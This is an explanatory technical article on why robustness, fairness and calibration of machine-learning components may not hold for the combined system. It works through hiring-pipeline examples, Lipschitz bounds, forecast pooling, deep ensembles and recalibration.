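# Why robustness, fairness and calibration can fail when neural networks are combined

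## What it means for a property to survive composition

Composition means building a system out of parts. Many products that use machine learning contain several learned models, with ordinary code passing data between them. Baidu's self-driving system Apollo, for instance, combines 18 models (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021, *Feature Interactions on Steroids*). Engineers often test such models one at a time. They may check that a model keeps its answer when the input changes slightly (robustness), that it treats groups of people alike (fairness), or that its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen (calibration).

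A property composes if a system has it whenever all of the system's parts have it. Whether robustness, fairness and calibration compose matters because much of the evidence about AI systems concerns single parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines such as drones and self-driving cars, says that researchers often evaluate components in isolation and that the resulting evidence does not automatically imply that the complete machine is safe.

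### Components and three ways to combine them

A component is a learned model, or a fixed processing step, that forms one part of a larger system. Hiring software is a convenient example because employers already buy it in pieces. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska et al., 2023) cites one count of more than 250 AI tools for human resources and reports that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates. Suppose a firm uses three components. A CV reader extracts fields such as years of experience and past job titles from each CV. A scoring model turns those fields into a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the applicant would do well in the job. A shortlisting step, one line of ordinary code, passes on everyone who scores above 0.6.

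The CV reader and the scoring model are in series composition, which means that the output of one is the input of the next. The scoring model receives only the fields that the reader outputs, not the CV, so it cannot recover any information the reader drops.

Now suppose the firm buys two more scoring models from other vendors, runs all three on the same applicant and averages their scores. That is parallel composition. The firm could also multiply the scores or combine the models' decisions by vote.

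The shortlisting step is an example of gating, in which one component decides which cases the next one receives. The next one might be a model that rates recorded video interviews, a kind of tool that employers already use for screening. A gate changes the population that later components work on without changing any applicant's data. Fabris and colleagues warn that in hiring, biased decisions at an early stage leave later stages with samples that misrepresent certain groups.

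Testing a combined system requires first deciding which of its outcomes to measure. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, illustrate this choice with college admissions. A student may care about getting into at least one college, and an offer may mean little without enough financial aid. The outcome to measure is then whether at least one college offers the student both admission and enough aid. For the hiring firm, the natural outcome is an invitation to interview. An end-to-end test, which checks the assembled system's final output, would measure invitations and ignore the intermediate scores.

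### Robustness and the Lipschitz constant

Write $f(x)$ for a model's decision on input $x$, and $d(x,x')$ for the distance between two inputs, however the tester chooses to measure it. The model is robust at $x$ within radius $r$ if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le r.$$

A robust model must keep its answer under every small change to the input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that harmful changes take fairly little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. A model can therefore pass a test with random noise even though a tiny change to the input would flip its answer. Researchers call robustness to even the worst small change adversarial robustness.

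The robust radius at $x$ is the size of the smallest change to $x$ that alters the decision. Computing it exactly is NP-complete even for standard networks, so no known method stays fast as the network grows. In practice, as *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) explains, researchers bound the radius from both sides. An attack that finds a change that alters the decision gives an upper bound, and a proof that no change up to some size alters it gives a lower bound.

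Robust does not mean right. A model that rejects every applicant is perfectly robust. For that reason the usual yardstick is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change:

$$P\big(f(X) = Y \text{ and } f \text{ is robust at } X \text{ within } r\big).$$

Many components, the CV reader among them, output something richer than a decision, and there the more useful quantity is the Lipschitz constant. It is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs, or in symbols the smallest $L$ for which

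$$d(f(x), f(x')) \le L \, d(x,x') \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

A known Lipschitz constant makes it easy to compute a radius within which a classifier's decision is guaranteed not to change. If the classifier picks the class with the highest score, the top score leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, and the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant $L$ in Euclidean distance, then no change to the input smaller than $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can flip the decision. A margin of 2 guarantees a radius of about 1.41 when $L = 1$, but only about 0.14 when $L = 10$.

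### Fairness

Definitions of fairness come in two families, one about groups and one about individuals. For groups, let $\hat Y = 1$ stand for a positive decision, $A$ for the group a person belongs to, and $Y = 1$ for a person who is in fact qualified. Demographic parity holds if each group receives the positive decision at the same rate:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1).$$

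Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among qualified people only:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 1) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1).$$

If the firm shortlists 30 of 100 men and 60 of 200 women, it satisfies demographic parity. Checking equal opportunity also requires knowing who was qualified, which is often hard to find out for rejected applicants.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A firm can satisfy parity by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it picks the same percentage of each. And if the groups differ in the share of members who are qualified, even a perfect predictor violates parity. Some researchers use a looser version of parity, based on the "80% rule" in the legal literature,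 which is violated only when one group's selection rate is 80% of the other's or less.

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar in the ways that matter for a task have similar chances of each outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, this means $|p_u - p_v| \le D(u,v)$, where $p_u$ and $p_v$ are the chances that persons $u$ and $v$ get a yes, and $D(u,v)$ measures how much they differ in those ways.

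### Calibration and coverage

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the cases given probability $q$, the event happens a fraction $q$ of the time:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \text{forecast} = q) = q.$$

If the scoring model is calibrated, 70% of the applicants it scores at 0.7 should turn out to do well. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing between applicants, for example if it gives every applicant the overall success rate.

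The standard measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency. To estimate it, a tester sorts cases into bins of similar forecasts, takes the gap between average forecast and average outcome in each bin, and weights the gaps by bin size:

$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{n_\ell}{n}\, \big|\bar Y_\ell - \bar Z_\ell\big|,$$

where bin $\ell$ holds $n_\ell$ of the $n$ cases, with average outcome $\bar Y_\ell$ and average forecast $\bar Z_\ell$. The estimate needs some care. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that opposite errors can cancel inside a bin. Say a bin holds 50 applicants with a forecast of 0.62, of whom half do well, and 50 with a forecast of 0.68, of whom 80% do. The average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.65, so the bin contributes no error at all, though every forecast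 in it is off by 0.12. Sampling noise mostly pushes the other way, and according to *V-ECE* (2026) the binned estimate tends on the whole to overstate the error. It also depends on how many bins the tester picks. Small differences in reported calibration error between a part and a whole deserve some suspicion for this reason.

Some models express uncertainty as a range or a set of answers instead of a probability. Coverage is how often the truth falls inside. A common way to get a chosen coverage, say 90%, is conformal prediction. In its simplest version the builder sets aside some labelled cases, computes for each a number that measures how badly the model's prediction missed, and finds the cut-off that about 90% of those numbers stay below. For a new case the set then contains every answer whose miss would fall under the cut-off. If the new case comes from the same source as the ones set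 aside, the method guarantees

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(X)$ is the set and $\alpha$ the tolerated share of misses, here 0.1. With 99 cases set aside, coverage lands between 90% and 91%.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that this guarantee holds on average over cases. It could hold with 95% coverage for four-fifths of the applicants and 70% for the remaining fifth. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) aims to measure how far a method is from meeting the stronger requirement of 90% coverage for each kind of input. Calibration and both group definitions of fairness are also averages, with calibration taken over all the cases that share a forecast. Robustness at an input and individual fairness involve no averaging over cases.

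### What "composes" means

Computer scientists have a precise notion for this. Charpentier and Chandy (2000), in *Reasoning about Composition Using Property Transformers and Their Conjugates*, call a property $X$ universal if, for all systems $F$ and $G$ that can be combined,

$$X(F) \text{ and } X(G) \;\Rightarrow\; X(F \circ G),$$

where $F \circ G$ is the combined system. Their toy model is a bag of coloured balls, with composition as the pouring together of two bags. "No ball in the bag is blue" is universal. "Exactly one ball in the bag is red" is not, as anyone can check.

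A claim that robustness, fairness or calibration composes applies to one way of combining components. For example, a property composes under series composition if every chain of components that have it also has it. Parallel composition and gating have to be considered separately. Unlike in the example of the balls, the property can also be measured differently for each component. A small change means a few altered letters for the CV reader, but slightly different numbers in the fields for the scoring model. Both can be called robust even though they were tested against different kinds of change, so a claim about the chain has to connect the two.

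In the strict form described so far, the whole has the property at the same strength as the parts. In a weaker form, the whole has the property with some loss that one can compute from the parts. Charpentier and Chandy allow for something similar when they informally call a property compositional if designers can deduce it for the system by a simple rule. Mass qualifies because the system's mass is the sum of the masses of its parts. Temperature doesn't seem to qualify, since it depends in complicated ways on shape, insulation, position and other factors.

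Lipschitz constants show both forms at once. For a chain of functions $f_1, \dots, f_K$, Brau and colleagues give the rule

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f_K \circ \cdots \circ f_1) \le \mathrm{Lip}(f_1) \times \cdots \times \mathrm{Lip}(f_K).$$

If the CV reader has Lipschitz constant 2 and the scoring model has constant 3, and the reader's output and the scorer's input use the same distance, the chain has constant at most 6. This guarantee is weaker than either part's. If every constant is at most 1, the product is at most 1 however long the chain, so "Lipschitz constant at most 1" composes in series in the strict form. The weaker form is useful only while the loss stays small. For example, chaining ten components with constant 2 gives a valid bound of 1,024, but it is too loose to be much use.

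Equalized odds, a fairness property defined by Hardt and colleagues, survives any later step that uses only the model's score. It is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires equal acceptance rates across groups among unqualified people as well as qualified ones. A score meets it if, once we know whether a person is qualified, the person's group gives no further information about the score. The group then gives no further information about anything computed from the score alone, so a shortlisting step that applies the same cut-off to everyone also meets equalized odds, whatever the cut-off.

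### Counterexamples and failure rates

The definition covers all systems, so a single system that fails even though every part passes is enough to show that a property does not survive composition. This holds even if nobody would ever build that system.

A counterexample shows that a property can fail under composition, but not how often it fails in real systems. Estimating a failure rate requires defining a population of systems by which models people combine, on what data and with what cut-offs, and the rate may well differ between populations. If a hundred assembled systems have passed their end-to-end tests, that is decent evidence about the next one of the same sort, but it does not restore the guarantee.

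Dwork and Ilvento's theorems on failure show only that some combinations of fair classifiers are unfair. They use a small simulation to examine how large and how frequent such failures are. They also suspect that the problem is common in practice, and they cite observational studies of online advertising because the theorems can't support that claim.

Which of the two matters depends on the use. Kästner and colleagues observe that software engineers routinely divide systems in ways they know to be imperfect, and that this usually works. Most plugins for the blogging software WordPress run side by side without trouble. A low failure rate is a good reason to continue this practice, but not when an attacker is looking for failures, because the attacker doesn't choose cases at random.

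### Why engineers expect properties to compose

The expectation that properties survive composition comes from ordinary software, where it has worked well. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* set out axioms and rules of inference for proving properties of programs, including a rule for programs run in series. Suppose that whenever condition $P$ holds before the first program runs, $R$ holds after it, and that whenever $R$ holds before the second program runs, $Q$ holds after it. Then whenever $P$ holds before the two programs run in series, $Q$ holds after them, and we can conclude this without examining the code of either program.

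Engineers rarely write such proofs, but they rely on the same idea. Kästner and colleagues describe a tax program with three modules, which compute the adjusted gross income, work out the deductions and write the return. Each module has a specification, a statement of what it must output for any valid input, so its output is either right or wrong. If all three modules are right for the inputs they receive, the tax return is right. If the return is wrong, an engineer can check the modules one by one to find the faulty one, and repairing it never makes the system less correct. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, adds that a developer can rely on the deductions module without access to its code, and that separate teams can build and test their parts in parallel.

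*Composing Specifications*, a 1993 paper by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, deals with components whose guarantees hold only if their surroundings, including the other components, behave as assumed. The reasoning is then circular, because each component's guarantee depends on the others'. The paper shows that this circular reasoning is valid under suitable conditions, and that without them the conclusion may not follow. Ehmety and Paulson, in *Program Composition in Isabelle/UNITY*, later checked part of Charpentier and Chandy's theory by computer. Properties of the form "this condition always holds" turned out to be universal, as expected, but properties of the form "this will eventually lead to that" are generally not. Ehmety and Paulson also found that one of the original hand proofs was wrong and had to devise a new one.

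What all of this relies on is a specification for every part, and learned models generally come without one.

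## Calibrated forecasts that lose calibration when averaged, from 1995

Parallel composition does not preserve calibration, even when each forecaster is perfectly calibrated. If several such forecasters judge the same cases and someone averages their probabilities, the average is uncalibrated unless the forecasters always agree. Statisticians proved versions of this from 1995 onwards, well before deep neural networks were widely used.

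### Two coins

Suppose someone flips two fair coins, with results $X_1$ and $X_2$ that equal 1 for heads and 0 for tails. An event then happens with probability $(X_1+X_2)/2$, so it is certain after two heads, impossible after two tails, and 50% likely after one of each. One forecaster sees only the first coin, and another sees only the second.

A forecaster who sees heads knows that the hidden coin is equally likely to make the event certain or to leave it an even chance, so the right forecast is 75%. After tails it is 25%. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, because the event does happen in 75% of the cases where either of them says 75%, and in 25% of the cases where either says 25%. Their average behaves differently:

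| Coins | Share of cases | Forecasts | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 25% | 75% and 75% | 75% | 100% |
| One of each | 50% | 75% and 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Two tails | 25% | 25% and 25% | 25% | 0% |

Whenever the average is 75%, the event happens every time. The average is underconfident, meaning its probabilities are too close to the event's overall frequency, here 50%. Neither forecaster has made a mistake. When both say 75%, each has seen a different head, but their average is still 75%, just as it would be if both had looked at the same coin.

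### The general proof

Let $Y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be two calibrated forecasts, and let $M$ be their average. Among the cases where $p_1 = q$, calibration means that $Y$ averages $q$, so $Y p_1$ averages $q^2$, exactly as $p_1^2$ does. Taking all values of $q$ together, and doing the same for $p_2$, gives

$$E[Y p_i] = E[p_i^2].$$

Substituting this into the expression for the average gives

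$$E[YM] - E[M^2] = \frac{E[p_1^2] + E[p_2^2]}{2} - \frac{E[(p_1+p_2)^2]}{4} = \frac{E[(p_1-p_2)^2]}{4}.$$

If $M$ were calibrated too, the left side would be zero. But the right side is positive if the two forecasts ever differ, so in that case $M$ can't be calibrated. In the coin example, the forecasts differ by 0.5 in half of the cases, so the right side is $0.125/4 = 0.03125$. Computing the left side directly from the table also gives $0.3125 - 0.28125 = 0.03125$.

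Because $M$ and $Y$ have the same overall mean, a positive result means that the event tends to happen more often than the forecast $M$ when $M$ is high, and less often when $M$ is low. If the weights are $w$ and $1-w$ instead of equal, the factor $1/4$ becomes $w(1-w)$, which is positive unless one forecaster gets all the weight.

The same quantity also measures how much averaging improves accuracy. In the coin example, each forecaster has a mean squared error of 0.1875 and the average forecast has 0.15625, an improvement of 0.03125. If the average forecast's probabilities were right, its error would be 0.21875. Its actual error is lower than that by 0.0625, or twice 0.03125. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that both relations hold for any number of forecasters with fixed weights and for a large family of accuracy measures.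 The average forecast is more accurate than the forecasters are on average, by an amount equal to their disagreement, suitably measured. If the forecasters are realistic about their own accuracy, the underconfidence is twice the expected disagreement. Under these measures, then, averaging such forecasts cannot improve accuracy without losing calibration.

### From Dawid to Gneiting and Ranjan

Statisticians call a weighted average of probability forecasts a linear pool. According to *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017), the economist Clive Granger showed in 1989 that an equal-weight average wastes information if half of what each forecaster knows is shared and half is private. In 1995, Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera showed, without assuming this split, that no weighted average of two calibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no event is the best forecast one could make from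 them, unless one forecaster already knew everything the other did.

In 2004, Hora extended the problem to forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. He proved that mixing two different calibrated distributions always gives an uncalibrated one. In 2010, Ranjan and Gneiting returned to yes-or-no events, covered any number of forecasters and proposed a correction. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011; journal version 2013) brought these results together with a much shorter proof that also shows the direction of the error.

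The proof uses a standard check on forecasts of quantities. For every value $y$, the forecaster states the probability $F(y)$ that the outcome will be $y$ or less. If the forecaster is calibrated, then $F(Y)$, the value of $F$ at the actual outcome $Y$, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is $1/12$. If the forecast is too wide, outcomes fall near its middle too often and the variance is smaller. For a linear pool, $F(Y)$ is the weighted average of the members' values. When the members are calibrated, each of these values has variance $1/12$, so their average has a smaller variance, and the pool is too wide, unless the values are always equal.

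Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, explain the extra width with a formula for the pool's variance, which equals the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means around the pool's mean. The pool therefore gets wider as the forecasters differ more, even though people combine forecasters because they differ. Suppose one forecaster expects 18 degrees and another 22, each with a standard deviation of 2. With equal weights, the pool has variance $4 + 4 = 8$ and a standard deviation of about 2.8. Yet someone with all the evidence behind both forecasts would usually be surer than either forecaster alone.

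### Correcting the pool

The correction that Ranjan and Gneiting proposed is the beta-transformed linear pool. It first averages the forecasts as usual and then passes the result through a fixed increasing curve:

$$G(y) = B_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_i w_i F_i(y)\Big),$$

where $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. The builder fits $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the weights $w_i$ to past forecasts and outcomes. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the curve is a straight line and nothing changes. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ it leaves 0.5 where it is, but turns 0.75 into 0.84 and 0.25 into 0.16. In the coin example this moves the average the right way but not far enough. With $\alpha = \beta = 5$, the 0.75 becomes 0.95, and larger values bring it as close to 1 as one likes.

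Gneiting and Ranjan first tested the method on simulated data, where the outcome was the sum of several random inputs plus noise. Three forecasters each knew one shared input and one private input, and each gave the correct distribution given what they knew. Gneiting and Ranjan fitted the pools on 500 cases and tested them on another 500. They then did the same with two-day forecasts of the maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, using 500 days for fitting and 559 for testing. They derived these forecasts from eight runs of a weather model.

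| | Members | Linear pool | Beta-transformed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, variance of $F(Y)$ (ideal 0.083) | 0.081 to 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.084 |
| Simulation, typical standard deviation | 1.73 to 1.79 | 1.94 | 1.57 |
| Seattle, variance of $F(Y)$ (ideal 0.083) | 0.067 to 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.072 |
| Seattle, typical standard deviation | 1.96 to 2.21 | 2.15 | 1.77 |

In both tests the linear pool was too wide, as the theorem implies. It still scored better than each of its members on a standard measure of overall accuracy, the logarithm of the probability density given to the actual outcome. The beta-transformed pool scored better still. In a third test, on daily returns of the S&P 500 share index, the beta transformation barely improved the score, from 3.469 to 3.470, because the linear pool was only slightly too wide.

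Gneiting and Ranjan prove that, for continuous forecasts, some choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the correction always gives $F(Y)$ the right variance, but they point out that a forecast can have the right variance and still be uncalibrated. The proof therefore does not establish that the beta-transformed pool will be calibrated if its two sources are, although Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) draw that conclusion in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*.

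### Shared and private information

How much calibration a pool loses depends on how much each forecaster knows that the others don't. Satopää gives the example of two calibrated doctors. One sees only a patient's MRI scan and the other only a blood test, and each puts the chance that the patient is healthy at 90%. Their average is also 90%, but Satopää argues that anyone who saw both results would be more than 90% confident.

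That conclusion depends on how common health is among such patients. If half of them are healthy and the two tests err independently, Bayes' rule multiplies the two forecasts' odds of 9 to 1, giving 81 to 1, or about 99%. But if 95% of them are healthy, a 90% forecast means each doctor saw something slightly worrying, and the two forecasts together imply about 81%. The right correction moves the average away from the base rate, which can be down or up.

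When forecasters share nearly all their information, their average needs little correction. In 1906, 787 visitors to a country fair looked at the same ox and guessed its weight. Their average was 1,197 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. The Good Judgment Project, which collected thousands of forecasts about world events, was closer to the case of the two doctors, because its questions required specialised knowledge that forecasters were unlikely to share. Pushing the average forecast away from 50% made it significantly more accurate.

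Replacing the average with a median doesn't solve the problem. Satopää considers any rule whose result lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts whenever forecasters disagree, which in practice includes nearly all medians and trimmed averages. If each forecaster has a finite amount of information, no such rule uses all the information in calibrated forecasts, though its result might still happen to be calibrated. For forecasts of quantities, a popular alternative is to average the forecasters' quantiles, such as their medians and 90% points, instead of their probabilities. Krüger shows that, under mild conditions, the resulting forecast is more confident than the linear pool but still not calibrated.

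Averaging preserves one weak form of calibration. If each forecaster's average probability over all cases matches the event's frequency, the pool's average probability does too. In the coin example, the average forecast is 50% and the event happens half the time, so a test that compares only these two numbers would not detect the pool's miscalibration.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities of several neural networks trained separately on the same task. For such classifiers, calibration usually concerns only the class with the highest predicted probability.

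Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, start from the fact that, on any image, each member assigns its own top class at least as much probability as it assigns the ensemble's top class. The ensemble's average confidence therefore cannot exceed its members' average confidence. Suppose each member is calibrated overall, meaning that its average confidence equals its accuracy. If the ensemble were too, its accuracy could not exceed its members' average accuracy. Developers build ensembles to beat that average, and an ensemble that does so cannot be calibrated, even in this overall sense, if all its members are.

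The inequality also gives a minimum size for the effect. If averaging raises accuracy by 5 points without raising confidence, the ensemble moves at least 5 points towards underconfidence. Whether this improves or worsens calibration depends on how overconfident or underconfident the members were.

Wu and Gales tested this on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing. They trained four kinds of network and built ensembles of ten networks of each kind. One kind, LeNet, is a small design from 1998, and the other three are much larger and more modern. The calibration error in their results below is the expected calibration error with 15 bins.

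| Network | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | Calibration error, single | Calibration error, ensemble | Calibration error, ensemble recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.1% | 49.2% | 2.86% | 11.55% | 2.19% |
| DenseNet-100 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 11.72% | 2.54% | 1.83% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 9.41% | 1.58% | 1.56% |
| Wide ResNet | 80.1% | 83.5% | 4.76% | 3.22% | 1.82% |

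Averaging reduced the calibration error of the three modern networks and quadrupled that of LeNet. The individual modern networks were overconfident, and averaging partly offset this by shifting them towards underconfidence. LeNet was much less overconfident to begin with. Averaging raised its accuracy by 7 points, which shifted it towards underconfidence by at least as much, and it had little overconfidence to offset that shift. Wu and Gales wrote partly in response to what they call "contradictory" observations by Rahaman and Thiery and by Wen and colleagues, both from 2020, about how the calibration of members relates to that of the ensemble. The table shows that networks with different initial amounts of overconfidence can produce both patterns.

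The improvement for DenseNet-100 depended on its members being badly calibrated. When Wu and Gales calibrated the members first, the ensemble was underconfident for all three designs they plotted. Modern networks are not always overconfident to begin with. In *Wisdom of Committees*, Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020) noticed that the image classifiers in their experiments were often slightly underconfident, and averaging would tend to make that worse.

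A further test by Wu and Gales comes closest to checking parts separately and then assembling them. They averaged the four recalibrated ensembles with equal weights. None of the ensembles had a calibration error above 2.2%, but the combined system had an error of 12.24%, which is far too large to be explained by the choice of bins. Most of the error came from including LeNet, which is much less accurate than the others and presumably disagrees with them often. When Wu and Gales instead chose the weights to fit held-out data, LeNet's weight fell to 2% and the combined error to 2.24%. Leaving LeNet out and weighting the other three nearly equally gave an error of 1.89%.

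The general results do not depend on what produces the forecasts. For example, the proof for averages applies to several language models that each state a probability for the same event, provided that each model is calibrated and they sometimes disagree.

### Recalibrating after pooling

Since averaging undoes the members' calibration, the natural remedy is to recalibrate the combined output. Wu and Gales used temperature scaling, which divides the logarithms of the class probabilities by a constant called the temperature, then converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. A temperature above 1 makes the forecasts less confident, and one below 1 makes them more confident. Wu and Gales chose the temperature that minimised calibration error on the 5,000 tuning images.

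A single temperature for the ensemble's output reduced LeNet's error from 11.55% to 2.19%. Using a separate temperature for each member before averaging reduced it only to 3.24%. For the equal-weight mixture of all four ensembles, one more temperature applied at the end cut the error from 12.24% to 2.18%. Setting different temperatures for six ranges of confidence reduced the error further in some cases, such as from 1.83% to 1.31% for DenseNet-100, but not for LeNet.

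Recalibration needs data on how the combined system performs, which tests of the members alone don't provide. Setting aside 5,000 training images for this lowered the accuracy of a single DenseNet-100 by about 0.7 points. When there are few past cases, the extra parameters of a correction may do more harm than good, and Gneiting and Ranjan accept that the plain linear pool might then be better. A similar problem affects the choice of weights. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research, that simple equal-weight averages often beat sophisticated weighting schemes that should be better in theory.

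In Wu and Griffin's economic forecasts, recalibration helped a poorly calibrated pool but did not significantly help pools that were already close to calibrated. The first pool combined four models of US inflation. It failed three of four tests of whether $F(Y)$ was spread evenly between 0 and 1, mainly because it predicted too much inflation. After recalibration by any of their six methods, it passed all four. The other pools forecast nine exchange rates and were already close to calibrated. No method significantly improved their accuracy score, and some made it significantly worse. Wu and Griffin prove that, on average, recalibration can't improve this score by more than a certain measure of how far $F(Y)$ is from being evenly spread. The possible gain for the exchange-rate pools was therefore small, and errors in estimating the correction can easily outweigh a gain that small.

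A pooled forecast can also look calibrated overall when it is miscalibrated in individual periods. In one of Wu and Griffin's simulations, the forecasters alternated between close agreement and wide disagreement. The pool was too narrow in some periods and too wide in others, and these errors largely cancelled over the whole sample. A fixed correction learned from all past data therefore changed almost nothing. A correction that kept adapting to recent outcomes scored better in all ten repetitions.

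Even a well-recalibrated pool may be less informative than a forecast based on everything the forecasters know. The coin example loses no information, because changing 75% to 100% and 25% to 0% gives the true chance every time. But in Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation, the corrected pool had a typical standard deviation of 1.57, while someone who knew all the forecasters' inputs could have achieved 1. The pool combines shared and private information into one number, and no later adjustment of that number can separate them.

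## Robust layers and stacked defences, from 2013

Networks that are each robust may not be robust when connected in series. The first can magnify small changes to its input, so that the second receives larger changes than it was tested on.

### A change of scale

Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by ten, $g(x) = 10x$, and, when used alone as a classifier, decides by the sign of its output. At $x = 0.1$ the output is 1, and the sign changes only once $x$ falls to 0, so the robust radius is 0.1. The second stage outputs yes if its input is above 0.5 and no otherwise, so its radius at an input of 1 is 0.5.

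| | Input | Decision flips at | Robust radius | Test with changes up to 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | pass |
| Second stage alone | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | pass |
| Chain | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | fail |

Lowering $x$ from 0.1 to 0.02 lowers the second stage's input from 1 to 0.2 and changes the chain's answer from yes to no. The first stage's robustness test is irrelevant here because the second stage uses the number it receives, not just its sign. Fixed preprocessing steps can magnify changes in the same way.

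A weaker guarantee does hold. Suppose the first stage has Lipschitz constant $L$ and the second stage has robust radius $r_2$ at the input it receives, $g(x)$. A change of size $s$ to $x$ moves $g(x)$ by at most $Ls$. If $Ls$ is smaller than $r_2$, the second stage keeps its decision. The radius of the chain is therefore at least

$$\frac{r_2(g(x))}{L}.$$

In the example this gives $0.5/10 = 0.05$, which is exactly right. By the same reasoning, clearing the chain for changes up to 0.08 requires testing the second stage with changes up to 0.8, and it would fail that test.

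### Networks as chains of layers

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed how fragile such chains can be in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network choose a particular wrong class. One of their networks misread only 1.5% of handwritten digits in an ordinary test, but changes of about 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misread every digit in its training set. Random noise about 15 times as strong still left 51% of a sample of digits correctly classified.

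The product rule for Lipschitz constants also applies to the layers of a network. The constant of a matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the constant of the whole network is at most the product of the spectral norms. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) credits Szegedy and colleagues with this bound, apparently the first of its kind. Like any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, it can be combined with a classifier's margin on an input to give a radius within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change.

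The product is usually far too pessimistic. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares bounds calculated from layer constants with the largest stretch found among sampled inputs, for two well-known image classifiers:

| Network | Calculated bound | Largest stretch found |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2,510 | 0.0073 |
| GoogleNet | 9,670,000,000,000 | 0.048 |

The true constants lie between the two, because sampling can miss the worst pair of inputs. But dividing the margin by nearly ten trillion gives a radius too small to be useful in practice.

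The product is too large partly because it ignores direction. Multiplying the constants assumes that the change one layer stretches most comes out in the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer stretches horizontal distances tenfold and shrinks vertical ones tenfold, and the next does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

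The product also does not account for the units that ReLU sets to zero. Suppose a layer computes $10x$ and $-10x$, ReLU sets whichever is negative to zero, and the last layer adds the two. The layers' spectral norms are about 14.1 and 1.41, and their product is 20. But at most one of the two units is active for any input, so the network computes $10|x|$ and its true Lipschitz constant is 10.

### Tighter estimates

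*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* proves that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so researchers look for better upper bounds. In *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, Avant and Morgansen (2021) considered only inputs near a given one and tracked which units are zero there. Their guaranteed radii for two large networks, AlexNet and VGG-16, were the largest known at the time.

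Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, started from an existing method that covers all layers with one large matrix condition. The computation needed to check that condition grows steeply with the size of the network. They proved that the condition splits exactly into a series of small ones, one per layer. Their calculation passes a matrix from each layer to the next instead of a single number, so it tracks the directions in which a change can be large.

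Xu and Sivaranjani offer two algorithms. The more accurate one solves a small optimisation problem at each layer, taking the next layer's weights into account. The faster one replaces that problem with a formula. For the network that computes $10|x|$, the product gives 20, the formula gives 14.1, and the optimisation gives the true value of 10. In their experiments, the bounds were close to or better than those of the best earlier methods, and the calculation ran up to several thousand times faster. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) has the same aim for networks that mix different types of layer, including the convolutional and pooling layers common in image classifiers.

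These methods need the weights of every layer. A firm that buys two networks from different vendors and knows only one constant for each has to fall back on the product of those constants.

Not every system is a single line of stages. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, considers a language model that answers questions with the help of a retriever, a component that looks up relevant documents. A change to the question reaches the model by two routes, directly and through the documents. If the retriever has constant $K_r$, and the model has constant $K_D$ for changes to the documents and $K_X$ for changes to the question, the system's constant is at most

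$$K_D K_r + K_X.$$

With $K_r = 2$, $K_D = 3$ and $K_X = 1$, the bound is 7.

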